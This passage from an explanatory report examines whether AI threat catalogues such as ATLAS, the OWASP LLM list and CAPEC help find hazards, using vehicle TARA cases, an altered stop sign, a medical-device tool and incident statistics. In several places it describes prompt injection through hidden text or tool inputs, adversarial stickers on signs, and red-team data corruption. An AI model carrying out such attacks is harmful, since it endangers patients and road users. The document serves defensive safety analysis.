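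*LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) tested language models instead of human analysts. The researchers gave several models the names of six network threats, sometimes with worked examples, and asked which STRIDE categories applied. Classifying a threat that someone else has named is much easier than finding one in a hospital, so even perfect scores would be little evidence that the models could identify hazards.

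### The missing experiment

There are no known controlled tests of ATLAS, the OWASP lists or the NIST taxonomy in hazard identification, though some may exist. It is unclear how far the air traffic results apply to these catalogues. Raters in those experiments judged the quality of threats and controls, so an analysis could score well and still omit a major hazard. Catalogues might help more with AI systems, because fewer doctors and engineers know how prompt injection works than know about stolen passwords. But people may find it harder to work out how an attack on a model would affect a patient.

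A suitable experiment could follow the order that the air traffic experts recommended:

1. Teams of doctors, pharmacists and safety engineers, none with special knowledge of AI security, spend a day analysing the same hospital assistant with STPA and hand in a hazard log.
2. The researchers randomly give half of the teams a catalogue. All teams then have another half-day to extend their logs.
3. Assessors who do not know which teams had the catalogue compare each log with a reference list of hazards and causal scenarios.

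The extra half-day for everyone is essential, because people who keep looking usually find more even without a catalogue. Safety and security specialists should draw up the reference list independently before the experiment. It should include flaws that the researchers deliberately built into the assistant. Some of these flaws should need an attacker, such as one who hides text in a letter, and others should not, such as an approval screen that cuts off the end of a line.

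The main result would be each team's recall, separately for hazards and for causal scenarios. The assessors should also count wrong entries and duplicates, since a catalogue might add both. The number of teams needed in each group is roughly:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²

Here σ is the standard deviation of recall between teams, and d is the smallest improvement worth detecting. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a significance level of 5% and an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. If σ is 15 percentage points and d is 10, each group needs 36 teams. The first day's logs record how well each team did before it saw a catalogue. If recall on that day has a correlation of 0.7 with final recall, adjusting for it reduces the requirement to about 18 teams per group. With three people in each team, the experiment would still need 108 participants, compared with the 15 professionals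 in the air traffic experiment.

The researchers should report results separately for scenarios with an attacker and scenarios without one. Teams with the catalogue might find more attacks but fewer ordinary failures than teams that continued with STPA. Total recall could then rise even though the teams with the catalogue were more likely to miss the approval screen.

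## Case reports from vehicles and medical devices

Until someone runs such an experiment, the closest evidence about real products comes from case reports, in which a team applies a method to one system and publishes the result. A case report can show that a method is workable, how much effort it takes and what kinds of scenario it produces. It can't show that the team found every problem, because nobody has a complete list to check against, or that the method is better than another, unless someone analyses the same system both ways. Many of the reports are about vehicles, since UN regulations require manufacturers to assess security risks before a new type of vehicle can be approved.

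### The steps of a TARA

Vehicle engineers assess these risks through a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), following the standard ISO/SAE 21434. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (Marques, Villela and colleagues, 2026) explains the process using the standard's example, a headlamp system. A control unit sends the driver's lamp request over the car's internal network to a switch that powers the lamps. A gateway connects this network to the navigation unit, which has Bluetooth.

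1. The analysts define the item, which is the system under study, and its boundary.
2. They list the assets and the property each one needs. The lamp request, for example, needs integrity.
3. They write damage scenarios, the harmful consequences for road users. In the example, the headlamps go out at night and the car hits a tree.
4. They write threat scenarios, the possible causes of the damage. Here, a forged signal switches the lamps off.
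5. They work out attack paths, the deliberate steps that carry out a threat scenario. An attacker takes over the navigation unit through Bluetooth and makes it send false signals, which the gateway forwards to the switch.
6. They rate the impact and the feasibility of the attack and combine the two into a risk value from 1 to 5. The collision is severe and the attack has medium feasibility, so the risk is 4.
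7. They decide whether to reduce, avoid, share or accept the risk.

A damage scenario combines what STPA separates into a hazard, here a car travelling in the dark without headlamps, and a loss, here the collision. The threat scenario and its attack path together form a causal scenario with an attacker. A blown fuse could lead to the same hazard, but engineers study such faults separately, in a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) under another standard, ISO 26262.

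TARA scores also need care. Benyahya, Collen and colleagues (2025), in *TARA 2.0 for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, give a common formula for impact:

I = 10 × (s + f) + o + p

The letters stand for safety, financial, operational and privacy impact, each scored 0, 1, 10 or 100. A severe injury with no other consequences gets the same total, 1,000, as a severe financial loss. A hazard log should therefore record the safety score from a TARA rather than the total.

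### Where a catalogue entry enters

ISO/SAE 21434 does not prescribe a method. Analysts often use STRIDE to write the threat scenarios and a catalogue of attacks to fill in the attack paths. In a presentation for General Motors, Mackay (2021) noted that carmakers needed a model of attackers' behaviour for the attack path step.

Marques and colleagues use CAPEC, a MITRE catalogue of more than 500 attack patterns. For the forged lamp signal, they chose CAPEC-668, in which an attacker weakens the encryption of a Bluetooth connection and poses as a legitimate device. For the standard's second example, in which a flood of messages leaves the headlamps stuck on low beam, they chose CAPEC-666, which overloads a device's Bluetooth software. Both entries describe only the Bluetooth attack. The rest of each path depends on what the gateway forwards and how the lamps respond, which the analysts had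 to learn from the design of the car.

They also took their risk ratings from CAPEC. The flooding attack scored 2, as in the standard, but the forged signal scored 3 instead of 4. They attribute the difference to how they calculate feasibility and suggest that their figure may be more realistic, but the difference seems, from their tables, to come from severity. CAPEC gives the Bluetooth attack a typical severity of "High", one level below the top, whereas the standard puts a collision with a tree at the top level. With the top severity, their matrix would also have given 4. CAPEC is a general catalogue, so its rating doesn't reflect that this particular Bluetooth connection leads to a car's headlamps.

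The feasibility score adds 1, 3 or 5 points for the likelihood of an attack and 1, 3 or 5 for the skill it requires, so an attack wrongly counts as more feasible if it needs an expert than if a beginner could manage it. Reversing the skill scale would raise the flooding attack's feasibility score from 4 to 8 and its risk from 2 to 3, so the one result that matched the standard would no longer match it.

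A TARA can involve a lot of sorting. When Benyahya and colleagues analysed the main processing unit of a driverless public transport vehicle, Microsoft's threat modelling tool reported 550 threats. They removed duplicates and threats that existing controls dealt with, then grouped the rest into 40 threat scenarios. They drew attack trees using the vehicle's architecture, a UN list of threats, records of known software flaws and published taxonomies of attacks. One tree, for forged messages, contained six attack paths. Although they removed the threats that had controls, a hazard log should keep them.

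Some researchers think fixed lists are too general for this work. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that uses language models to generate attack trees from the details of a system's components. In four industry projects, the tool found 11 critical attack paths, which penetration testers confirmed. The carmakers and suppliers then fixed the problems. This is better evidence than most case reports provide because testers tried the attacks on real systems. However, we don't know how many paths the tool missed.

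### The threat list in UN Regulation 155

The UN list that Benyahya and colleagues used is Annex 5 of Regulation 155, which governs vehicle cybersecurity. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists 30 high-level threats to targets such as servers, communication channels, software updates and vehicle data, with examples of each. Manufacturers must consider all of them and "any other relevant risk".

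A few of the examples need no attacker. An administrator may share data by mistake, or personal data may stay in a car after its sale. None of the examples mentions machine learning, cameras or road signs. The closest are 16.3, interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors, and 32.1, which includes manipulating what a sensor measures, for instance with a magnet beside the gearbox.

An analyst could file a sticker on a stop sign under 32.1, since it also changes what a sensor records. The measure listed for 32.1, preventing and detecting unauthorised access, would be useless because the person with the sticker never touches the car. The annex lists a more helpful measure, comparing data from different sources, under the threat of falsified driving data. A car could compare the sign it sees with a map. A manufacturer that followed only the list might never consider this check, even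 though the clause on other relevant risks obliges it to consider altered signs.

### The Automotive Threat Matrix

Auto-ISAC, an organisation through which the car industry shares security information, released its own catalogue, the *Automotive Threat Matrix*, in March 2024. According to Auto-ISAC (2024), the matrix is modelled on ATT&CK. It draws on validated attacks and reproducible, peer-reviewed research, and its intended uses include threat and risk assessment. *Monitoring Vulnerabilities in Next-Generation Automotive Operating Systems* (2026) reports that the matrix contains 85 techniques.

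Two of the tactics are particularly relevant to safety. Affect Vehicle Function is closer to a hazard than most of what ATLAS contains, because the attacker's goal is to change what the vehicle does. An altered road sign would fit naturally under Manipulate Environment, but judging by the name, so would a fake mobile phone mast. Auto-ISAC's overview doesn't mention machine learning, so an analyst should read the individual techniques before assuming that the matrix covers attacks on trained models.

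The 2026 paper uses the matrix in a risk assessment by linking techniques into attack scenarios. Each scenario gets the feasibility rating of its least feasible technique. This is reasonable because the attacker has to complete every step, but it may exaggerate the risk of long attacks, since a scenario with five steps of medium feasibility gets the same rating as a scenario with one.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

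Engineers can't tell from a threat list how reliable a sign recogniser has to be. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, comes closer to answering that question. It adapts two older standards to machine learning. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without one, for example from a sensor's limits. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), the emphasis shifts from the implementation to the data and tools. The recommended measures include redundancy, robustness tests and more varied training data, which can help whether mud or a sticker has changed the sign.

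The same paper points out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes engineers have already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for the AI component, such as a maximum error rate. The paper argues that no such targets are available for Level 3 vehicles, which drive themselves under some conditions but may ask the driver to take over. So engineers can use the specification to check whether a recogniser misses fewer than one stop sign in 100,000, but they have to justify that figure themselves. Attacks make this harder, because an error rate measured in ordinary traffic doesn't predict how the model will perform on a sign that someone has altered to defeat it.

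### Vehicle analyses that include attacks on AI

No known published vehicle analysis uses ATLAS. The nearest example, *The Game-Theoretic Symbiosis of Trust and AI in Networked Systems* (2024), applies it to a city's traffic management system. A red team feeds the system corrupted sensor and GPS data to make it misjudge traffic, and makes small changes to the inputs to get past its defences. The paper doesn't name the city, and the case reads more like an illustration than a record of a real exercise. A hazard analyst would still have to work out, for instance, whether the wrong signals could delay an ambulance.

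Two European reports provide material for such an analysis. One, by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, maps a vehicle's functions to the sensors and AI techniques behind them, which would help an analyst identify which assets contain a trained model. It also discusses adversarial machine learning. The other, a cyber threat report by the French automated transport project PRISSMA, covers both adversarial machine learning and the threats in Annex 5. To judge how seriously to take an attack, an analyst can also use the four-level scale in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024), which runs from theoretical research to attacks carried out in practice and resembles the maturity grades in ATLAS.

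The most detailed analysis of learned perception, *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026), starts from five weaknesses of neural networks rather than from a catalogue. The networks can fail in unfamiliar conditions, run too slowly, be hard to explain, produce implausible results or react badly to small changes in their input. The paper applies a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) and a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) side by side to a camera system that detects objects and reads signs. It identifies five hazards and rates nine threats.

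Most of the weaknesses cause trouble both with and without an attacker, so the two analyses overlap. For example, a slow network may make the car brake too late on a busy street, and an attacker could slow the network with flickering lights. For the fifth weakness, Pavlitska and colleagues list misclassification "from crafted adversarial inputs" as a hazard in the HARA, although those attacks also appear in the TARA. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) has better wording, even though it studies attacks. One of its hazards is that the car fails to keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, and an engineer can use this hazard whatever causes the failure.

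Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that their risk levels are based on their own judgement, so the study's scenarios are more useful than its ratings.

### An altered stop sign

NIST gives the example of an evasion attack in which markings make an automated vehicle mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. According to NIST's *Traffic Sign Recognition Use Case Profile*, a sign recogniser separates or adjusts the colours in the camera image, selects regions that may contain a sign, and classifies them with a deep learning model. The table uses invented details to trace the attack from the catalogue to the hazard and the loss.

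| Stage | Altered stop sign |
|---|---|
| Catalogue entry | Evasion: an attacker alters the input to a model in use |
| Asset and property | The label that the recogniser sends to the car's planning software; integrity |
| Threat scenario | Someone puts stickers on a stop sign, and the recogniser reports a speed limit |
| Attack path | The attacker designs the stickers on a similar model and attaches them at night |
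| Unsafe control action | The planning software does not order the car to brake |
| Hazard | The vehicle enters a junction without stopping |
| Damage scenario | The vehicle enters the junction and hits a cyclist |
| Loss | The cyclist dies |

The analyst can easily miss this attack at the first step of the TARA, because the sign belongs to the road authority and lies outside the item, and a diagram of the car's control units and cables shows no route from a sticker to the brakes. The analyst can avoid this oversight by drawing the light that enters the camera as a data flow.

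The impact is severe, so the standard's matrix gives a risk of 4 if the attack's feasibility is medium and 3 if it is low. The attacker needs some expertise to design the stickers, but the equipment is cheap and anyone can reach the sign.

A competent safety team will already have the same hazard in its log. Joshi, Koda and Phadke (2025) warn in *Sequence-Preserving Dual-FoV Defense for Traffic Sign and Light Recognition in Autonomous Vehicles* that glare, rain, dirt and graffiti can cause dangerous misreadings. Ghosh, in a dissertation on the security of automated vehicles, adds poor maintenance and objects that partly hide a sign. If the log has one record per hazard, the team can add the stickers to the existing record as another causal scenario, alongside dirt and wear.

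The scenarios should stay separate because they need different measures. Mud will often make a sign unreadable, so the car could slow down whenever it approaches a junction without a legible sign. That wouldn't help against the stickers, because the recogniser reads the stickered sign as a clear speed limit sign. Comparing the sign with a map would help in both cases, but not with a muddy temporary stop sign at roadworks, which the map doesn't show.

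The security team may leave out graffiti because vandals aren't trying to deceive cars, and the safety team may leave it out because vandalism is deliberate.

The two analyses also rate risk differently. A hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) combines the severity of the harm with how often the situation arises and whether the driver could still prevent an accident. A threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) combines the impact of an attack with its feasibility. The log should therefore show each rating beside its own scenario rather than average the two.

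### SAMD, a tool for medical devices

Medical AI products often receive their data from other companies' equipment, which patients or hospitals connect themselves. An app that recommends insulin doses, for instance, may accept readings from several brands of glucose meter. Even a secure app can recommend a fatal dose if someone has tampered with the readings. In *SAMD*, Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026) present a tool that looks for such attacks while the manufacturer is still designing the product. It automates part of STPA-Sec, the security version of STPA. They think manufacturers can identify losses, hazards and control actions themselves but need help working out how an attacker could make a control action unsafe.

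The analyst gives SAMD a description of the product and a control structure that includes the connected devices. The tool also needs to know what kind of machine learning the product uses and which attacks could affect it, which another program, MedAIScout, can look up. SAMD then works in three stages:

1. It searches the product's documents for technologies such as Wi-Fi, operating systems and software libraries.
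2. It looks up each technology in CVE, a public database of known flaws in specific products, and retrieves the ten most recent records. A language model, GPT-4o, keeps the records of flaws that an attacker could use to feed false data to the AI.
3. For each remaining flaw, GPT-4o writes an attack scenario in five fixed stages based on ATT&CK, from reconnaissance to the impact on the patient.

SAMD uses CVE for the ways into the system and MedAIScout for the attack on the model. It doesn't use ATLAS. Hallajiyan and colleagues kept the attack the same in all scenarios for a given device, so these scenarios differ mainly in how the attacker gets in.

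The researchers tried SAMD on five products that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared for sale. The table shows how many CVE records SAMD selected, how many the researchers confirmed as relevant, and how many of the resulting scenarios two other language models judged correct in every step.

| Product | Purpose | Records selected | Records confirmed | Scenarios judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
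| d-Nav | Recommends insulin doses | 9 | 4 | 4 of 4 |
| ABMD | Measures bone density from CT scans | 8 | 6 | 6 of 6 |
| IDx-DR | Detects diabetic eye disease | 22 | 17 | 13 of 17 |
| KIDScore D3 | Helps to choose embryos for transfer | 1 | 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Oxehealth Vital Signs | Measures pulse and breathing from video | 17 | 8 | 8 of 8 |

Hallajiyan and colleagues report an average accuracy of 95.3% for the scenarios. This is the mean of the five products' percentages, so the single scenario for KIDScore counts as much as the 17 for IDx-DR. Overall, 32 of the 36 scenarios (89%) were judged correct. The judges were also language models, and nobody tried the attacks on the devices, so "correct" means that the steps seemed consistent and plausible, a much lower standard than that of Yang and colleagues' penetration tests.

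The search for flaws was less precise. Of the 57 records that SAMD selected, 36 (63%) were relevant. The researchers also checked 22 of the 108 rejected records and found none that had been wrongly rejected, which is reassuring, but the sample is small. If 12 of the 108 had been relevant, SAMD would have selected only three quarters of the relevant records it retrieved, and a random sample of 22 would have missed all 12 about one time in eighteen.

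Older flaws may never have reached that stage, because SAMD retrieves only the ten newest records for each technology. Of the 36 relevant flaws, 35 dated from 2025. A hospital with an old, unpatched server could be exposed to an older flaw that SAMD did not retrieve. Manufacturers also keep many technical details confidential, so the researchers' public sources left out some technologies. A manufacturer could run SAMD on its own complete specifications.

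The tool saves time. Hallajiyan and colleagues estimate that an analyst would need five and a half hours for IDx-DR, with its 54 records, whereas SAMD took about three minutes. However, they recommend that a person review the results. At their estimate of two minutes per record, checking the relevance of the 22 records selected for IDx-DR would take 44 minutes, not including time to read the scenarios.

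SAMD also covers only false data. GPT-4o has instructions to reject flaws that only interrupt a service. An attack that stops d-Nav from recommending a dose would therefore not appear, even though a diabetic patient who gets no insulin can die.

A safety analyst would also have to add accidental causes, as one of the scenarios for IDx-DR shows. The attacker exploits a flaw in a program for viewing medical images and changes the exposure settings in the data, so that the AI misjudges how far the eye disease has progressed. A technician who sets the camera's exposure wrongly might cause the same misdiagnosis, but SAMD starts from known software flaws and isn't designed to find such mistakes.

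## What incident records show catalogues leave out

Records of real failures provide a partial list of a system's hazards to check an analysis against, and nobody has a complete one. If a kind of failure has occurred several times and no catalogue entry describes it, the catalogue has a gap. This test is imperfect because people record some kinds of failure much more readily than others.

### The vote and the incidents behind the 2026 OWASP list

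OWASP based its earlier LLM lists on practitioners' judgement alone, but for the 2026 edition it also used records of what had gone wrong. According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. It then built programs called classifiers to read the records and sort them into categories, and 6,639 records had enough detail to sort. The practitioners' vote made up 75% of the ranking and the incidents 25%. The project's leaders kept the incidents' share low so that one unusual year could not override the judgement of hundreds of people.

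The vote and the incidents disagreed most about prompt injection and misinformation.

| Entry | Practitioners' vote | Incidents | Final place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | First | Outside the top ten | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | High | Close to the vote | 2 |
| Excessive agency | High | Close to the vote | 3 |
| Misinformation | Near the bottom | Near the top | 7 |

OWASP must have combined something more detailed than ranks, such as shares of the vote, or chosen the top entry by judgement, because a weighted average of the ranks would give a different order. Prompt injection came first in the vote and eleventh at best on incidents, so it would average at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Disclosure of sensitive information, which came about second on both, would average about 2 and top the list.

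Many of these records are also incidents only in a loose sense. An entry in a vulnerability database describes a flaw that somebody could exploit, whether or not anyone has.

OWASP counted incidents, not their cost, so its figures don't support Mend.io's (2026) conclusion, in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, that the most expensive failures have no attacker. Misinformation can also involve an attacker, such as someone who registers a web address that a model has invented. The data support the weaker conclusion that practitioners underestimate how often people and programs act on a model's credible mistakes.

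### Whether defences explain the missing prompt injections

OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to a "defense effect". It argues that teams work so hard to stop these attacks that few successful ones reach a public database. This is plausible, since a hospital that screens every outside letter for hidden instructions may block several attacks a year and have nothing to report.

However, this explanation has no known test, and several others would fit the same count. Attackers may rarely attempt injections. Victims may not notice them, since a doctor who receives a wrong draft can't easily tell whether a letter or the model caused the error. Or whoever classified the incidents may have filed successful injections under their consequences, such as a data leak.

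Researchers could test the explanation by comparing well-defended organisations with poorly defended ones. If OWASP is right, the poorly defended organisations should suffer many more successful injections per application. Researchers could also check logs of blocked attempts to see whether the defences were stopping many attacks.

OWASP also applies the explanation selectively. Companies have spent heavily on protecting personal data for decades, yet disclosure of sensitive information still ranks high on incidents. Steve Wilson, a co-chair of OWASP's AI security project, told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their prompt injections faster than models are learning to detect them. His claim and OWASP's explanation can both be true if the successful defences are outside the model, such as limits on what it may do, but OWASP would need evidence that most organisations have such limits.

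The low incident count does not justify lowering the hospital's rating for the hidden-text scenario. If OWASP's explanation is correct, the count is low because other organisations have defences, and a hospital without them is in more danger than the count suggests. Even if the explanation is wrong, the count may be low only because nobody recognised the attacks.

### One hundred security advisories

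A security advisory tells users that a software package has a flaw, which versions it affects and how serious it is. For *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026), Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues searched the advisories on GitHub, a site where developers share code, for terms such as "llm" and "openai". They found 295 advisories from January 2025 to January 2026, removed those for packages that had little to do with language models, and drew a random sample of 100 from the remaining 260. Two annotators independently matched each advisory in the sample to one or more entries in OWASP's 2025 list, then resolved their disagreements.

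| OWASP entry (2025) | Advisories |
|---|---|
| Supply chain | 44 |
| Excessive agency | 20 |
| Prompt injection | 18 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 17 |
| Unbounded consumption | 17 |
| Improper output handling | 12 |
| Data and model poisoning | 7 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 1 |
| System prompt leakage | 0 |
| Misinformation | 0 |

The annotators' initial labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.76, so trained people can apply the OWASP list fairly consistently, at least to technical descriptions of flaws.

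Misinformation is near the top of OWASP's incidents but absent from the sample of 100 advisories. The sample could have missed a few cases by chance, but not many. If six of the 260 advisories had concerned misinformation, a random sample of 100 would have missed all six only about one time in twenty.

Shifat and colleagues suggest that limits in reporting, rather than an absence of risk, may explain the two zeros. This explanation is likely, because maintainers publish an advisory when they can name a faulty package and, usually, a version that repairs it. If the hospital's assistant misstates a guideline, there is no faulty line of code to repair. System prompts usually belong to the organisation that builds an application, so a leaked one would rarely appear in an advisory about a shared package.

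The flaws were of familiar kinds. The most common let an attacker run code or commands, or involved software that rebuilt stored data without checking it. One advisory describes a flaw in the spacy-llm package that lets an attacker run code on a server. Its CWE label correctly identifies the coding error but does not show that an attacker could reach it through the package's prompt templates. Shifat and colleagues therefore recommend using CWE and the OWASP list together.

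The sample also bears on OWASP's explanation for the low count of prompt injections, because prompt injection ranks third here even though defenders were presumably working just as hard to prevent it. It may rank higher here because the annotators could give an advisory several labels. Of the 18 prompt injections, ten were also labelled as improper output handling, ten as excessive agency, and seven as both, so at least 13 had another label. In one such case, an attacker's prompt influenced the input to a tool, the software failed to check that input, and the tool ran it as a command. If OWASP's classifiers chose a single category for each record, they could have filed many cases like this under a category other than prompt injection.

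### How the source of records decides what looks rare

The number of records of a failure is the number of times it happens multiplied by the share of those occurrences that people record. The invented figures below show how much that share matters.

| Failure | Events | Share recorded | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone acts on a model's wrong answer | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| A prompt injection succeeds | 50 | 10% | 5 |
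| A software package has an exploitable flaw | 20 | 90% | 18 |

Software flaws make up 55% of the records but only 2% of the events. An analyst who ranked the three categories by number of records would put flaws first and wrong answers second, although wrong answers happen fifty times as often.

Advisory databases record a high share of the flaws in shared packages but almost none of the wrong answers. Databases of AI harms tend to receive cases that reach the news or the courts, so they may include a patient's death but omit a hundred wrong drafts that a pharmacist caught. This difference could explain why OWASP disagrees with Shifat and colleagues about misinformation. OWASP used both kinds of database, and most of its misinformation cases probably came from the one on harms. If so, its ranking by incidents depends partly on how many records each database supplied.

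The contents of incident records also depend on how the compiler defines an incident. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, an open dataset that draws on many public sources, counts real attacks, published vulnerabilities, researchers' demonstrations and findings by red teams. It also has one entry for each probe in garak, a program that tests language models for weaknesses, so its size partly reflects how many tests garak's developers wrote. It leaves out bias and unfairness unless there is also a security problem, such as stolen data. Each entry has a category, such as "real-world" or "research", and an analyst estimating how often something happens should use only the real-world entries.

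The dataset's compilers merge entries that share a vulnerability number, a source number or a web address, or that have similar titles and dates. Without this step, an attack that appears in three databases would count as three incidents, the same mistake as listing one causal scenario three times in a hazard log.

New laws can also change what gets recorded, even if the incidents themselves stay the same. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to warn a national response team within 24 hours when attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product. As Constantin (2026) notes in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do*, the law covers products and not how an organisation deploys an agent. A hospital would have nothing to report under this rule if it gave its assistant too many permissions or if its model misread a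 guideline. If the authorities publish totals, attacks on products may seem to have become more common because manufacturers now have to report them.

### Studies of what ATLAS lacks

Two studies have used incidents to look for gaps in ATLAS. In *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems*, Tidjon and Khomh (2022) analysed 15 attack scenarios from ATLAS, 13 from research papers and 60 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. They extracted techniques from the papers and the database to add to ATLAS. They also examined 854 collections of machine learning code, where the most frequent vulnerabilities were denial of service and buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. Both are long-standing software problems, like those in the advisories.

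The 2025 successor, *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* by Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, covers 93 threats, of which 26 come from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from research papers. The researchers used a system built on a language model to extract attackers' methods from more than 300 articles. They report several threats that ATLAS did not cover, including the theft of commercial language models through their public interfaces and leaks of memorised training data. ATLAS does have a technique for model extraction, so the theft of commercial models seems to be a new variant of a known attack.

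More than half of the 93 threats come from research papers, so the study mostly compares ATLAS with what researchers have shown or proposed. The paper also gives GPT-2, a language model with a different design, as an example of a convolutional neural network, which suggests that the labels need checking. The two studies share two authors and the same number of code collections, so they are not independent evidence that ATLAS is incomplete.

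The main limitation for a hazard analyst is that both studies looked for missing attacks and excluded any incident without an attacker. They could show that ATLAS omitted a way of stealing a model, but not that it omitted an overdose caused by a change of syrup.

Because of the same selection, neither study can show what share of AI incidents involves an attacker. Measuring that share would require classifying every incident in a database, including accidents. There is no known reliable figure, though one may exist. Any figure would apply only to the source it came from, since the share is 100% in the ATLAS case studies, by definition, and probably close to zero in a hospital's reports of drug errors.

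### Hazards that catalogues miss by design

The OWASP LLM list includes some accidents, unlike ATLAS and the NIST taxonomy, but these are usually caused by a fault in the model, its data, its permissions or the software around it. All three catalogues can leave out a hazard if nobody attacks and every component works as designed. They leave out others because the relevant entry ends with the model's output, before anyone has acted on it. The table gives six classes of hazard that catalogues leave out for one of these reasons, with invented examples from the hospital. H-1 is an approved order that is unsafe for the patient, and H-2 is the lack of an approved order for an urgently needed drug.

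| Class | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Changed operating conditions | The pharmacy switches to a syrup that is twice as strong. The assistant still drafts the old number of millilitres. | H-1 |
| Wrong specification | The vendor's requirements cover the dose of each drug but not how drugs combine. The assistant drafts two that are dangerous together. | H-1 |
| Unsafe interaction of working parts | When a doctor requests a replacement order, the record system cancels the old one at once. The assistant waits for a blood test before drafting the new one. | H-2 |
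| Human over-reliance | A junior doctor thinks a dose looks high, but approves it because the assistant has been right all month. | H-1 |
| Missing or late action | A patient develops a severe infection at night. The assistant drafts orders only when a doctor opens the record. | H-2 |
| Physical dynamics | Each daily dose is within the limit, but the patient's body clears the drug slowly and it builds up. | H-1 |

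The last example shows why a check of each order can fail. If a patient takes the same dose every day and the body removes half of the drug in *h* days, the amount just after a dose eventually rises to this multiple of the first dose:

1 / (1 − 2^(−1/h))

With a half-life of two days, the multiple is 3.4. If the patient's kidneys begin to fail and the half-life doubles to four days, the multiple rises to 6.3. The orders stay the same, so a program that compares each one with the maximum daily dose would pass them all.

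Some catalogues partly cover these hazards. Siva Kumar and colleagues' list of failures includes distributional shift, which would cover some changes in operating conditions. OWASP's entry on unbounded consumption covers a draft that arrives late because the server is overloaded, but not one that nobody requested. Over-reliance had its own OWASP entry in 2023, but as Respan points out, OWASP later renamed it misinformation and moved the focus from the user's behaviour to the model's output. The current entry could lead an analyst to ask why the dose was wrong, but probably not why the junior doctor ignored a well-founded doubt.

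Databases of AI incidents probably miss many of the same hazards. If the patient with the infection died, the hospital's report would probably say that antibiotics came too late. The assistant did nothing that night, so the investigators might never think of it, and nobody would send the case to a database of AI harms. The hospital's reports of drug errors and near misses are therefore a better source for these classes, if someone asks in each case what the assistant did and what it could have done.

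### Whether catalogues ever claimed to cover these hazards

ATLAS and NIST cover only attacks, so they have no duty to include the syrup and kidney incidents. OWASP likewise presents its LLM list as a guide to critical security risks. Invicti reports that OWASP limits the list to models used as components of an application, and says that neither this list nor OWASP's separate list for agents gives the full picture alone.

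The reply is less convincing for OWASP, because its list includes misinformation, which is a kind of accident. An analyst who sees an entry for wrong answers but none for missing ones could easily assume that OWASP considered missing answers and decided they rarely matter.

People also use the lists for more than their publishers intended. According to Respan, OWASP describes its documents as guidance, but auditors and corporate buyers treat them as a baseline. Suppose the hospital's purchasing department asks the vendor how it deals with each of the ten entries and receives ten good answers. The vendor has answered honestly and OWASP has delivered what it promised, but nobody has asked what happens when the pharmacy changes a syrup.

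The reply therefore shows that the publishers are not to blame, but a catalogue is still not enough for hazard analysis. The hospital needs another method for the six classes, and STPA already addresses most of them, including missing or late actions and unsafe interactions. Physical dynamics are harder to analyse because the analyst has to know how the drug behaves in the body.

### Why fixed categories cannot reveal a new one

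Sorting incidents into a list of categories shows how often each category occurs, but not whether one is missing, because every incident the sorter accepts goes into an existing category. Take the doctor who approves a draft for another patient with the same surname. A classifier that had to choose from the OWASP list might label this misinformation, although the draft was correct for the patient it named. The count for misinformation would rise by one, and the counts would not show the problem with surnames.

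OWASP evidently considered more than ten categories, because prompt injection could fall out of the top ten by incident count only if at least ten other categories had more incidents, and the published list has only nine others. Respan reports that OWASP chose not to add entries in 2026. For example, it put instructions hidden in images and sound under prompt injection, and model files passed off as something else under supply chain. OWASP's reason was that thin new categories would have fragmented the list without improving it. That makes sense for a list that people have to remember. But somebody had to think of each candidate category before the classifiers could count it, so even sorting incidents into twenty categories would have revealed only what the designers already had in mind.

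Incidents that do not fit a catalogue's categories are the best place to look for hazards the catalogue leaves out. OWASP excluded 1,075 records, 14% of the total, because they lacked enough detail. News reports of harm usually contain less technical information than security advisories, so accidents may be more common among the excluded records than among those OWASP sorted.

Shifat and colleagues let their annotators label an advisory "miscellaneous" if none of the ten OWASP entries fitted, and the annotators apparently did so several times. Of the 100 advisories, 63 had one label and 37 had more than one, including at least seven with three or more. That makes at least 63 + 2 × 37 + 7 = 144 labels, but the counts for the ten entries add up to only 136. The other eight or more were presumably "miscellaneous". The paper does not describe these advisories, but the annotated data are public,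 so another researcher could check whether they have anything in common.

A hospital can do the same with its own records. For each drug error or near miss, the team first writes down what happened as a causal scenario, without looking at any catalogue. It then adds catalogue tags, leaving the tag blank if no entry fits. Every few months, someone reads the untagged scenarios together. If three of them involve a drug that built up over several days, the team has found a pattern that belongs in the hazard log, whether or not a catalogue ever lists it.

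## Catalogues of threats to AI agents, checked against tool-using systems

The hospital would probably find more untagged scenarios if its assistant could act as well as write. Suppose the vendor adds tools that let it cancel orders, renew them and send messages, while a doctor still approves every new order. The assistant is then a tool-using agent, an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by calling software tools. Its actions could cause harm even if nobody reads what it writes.

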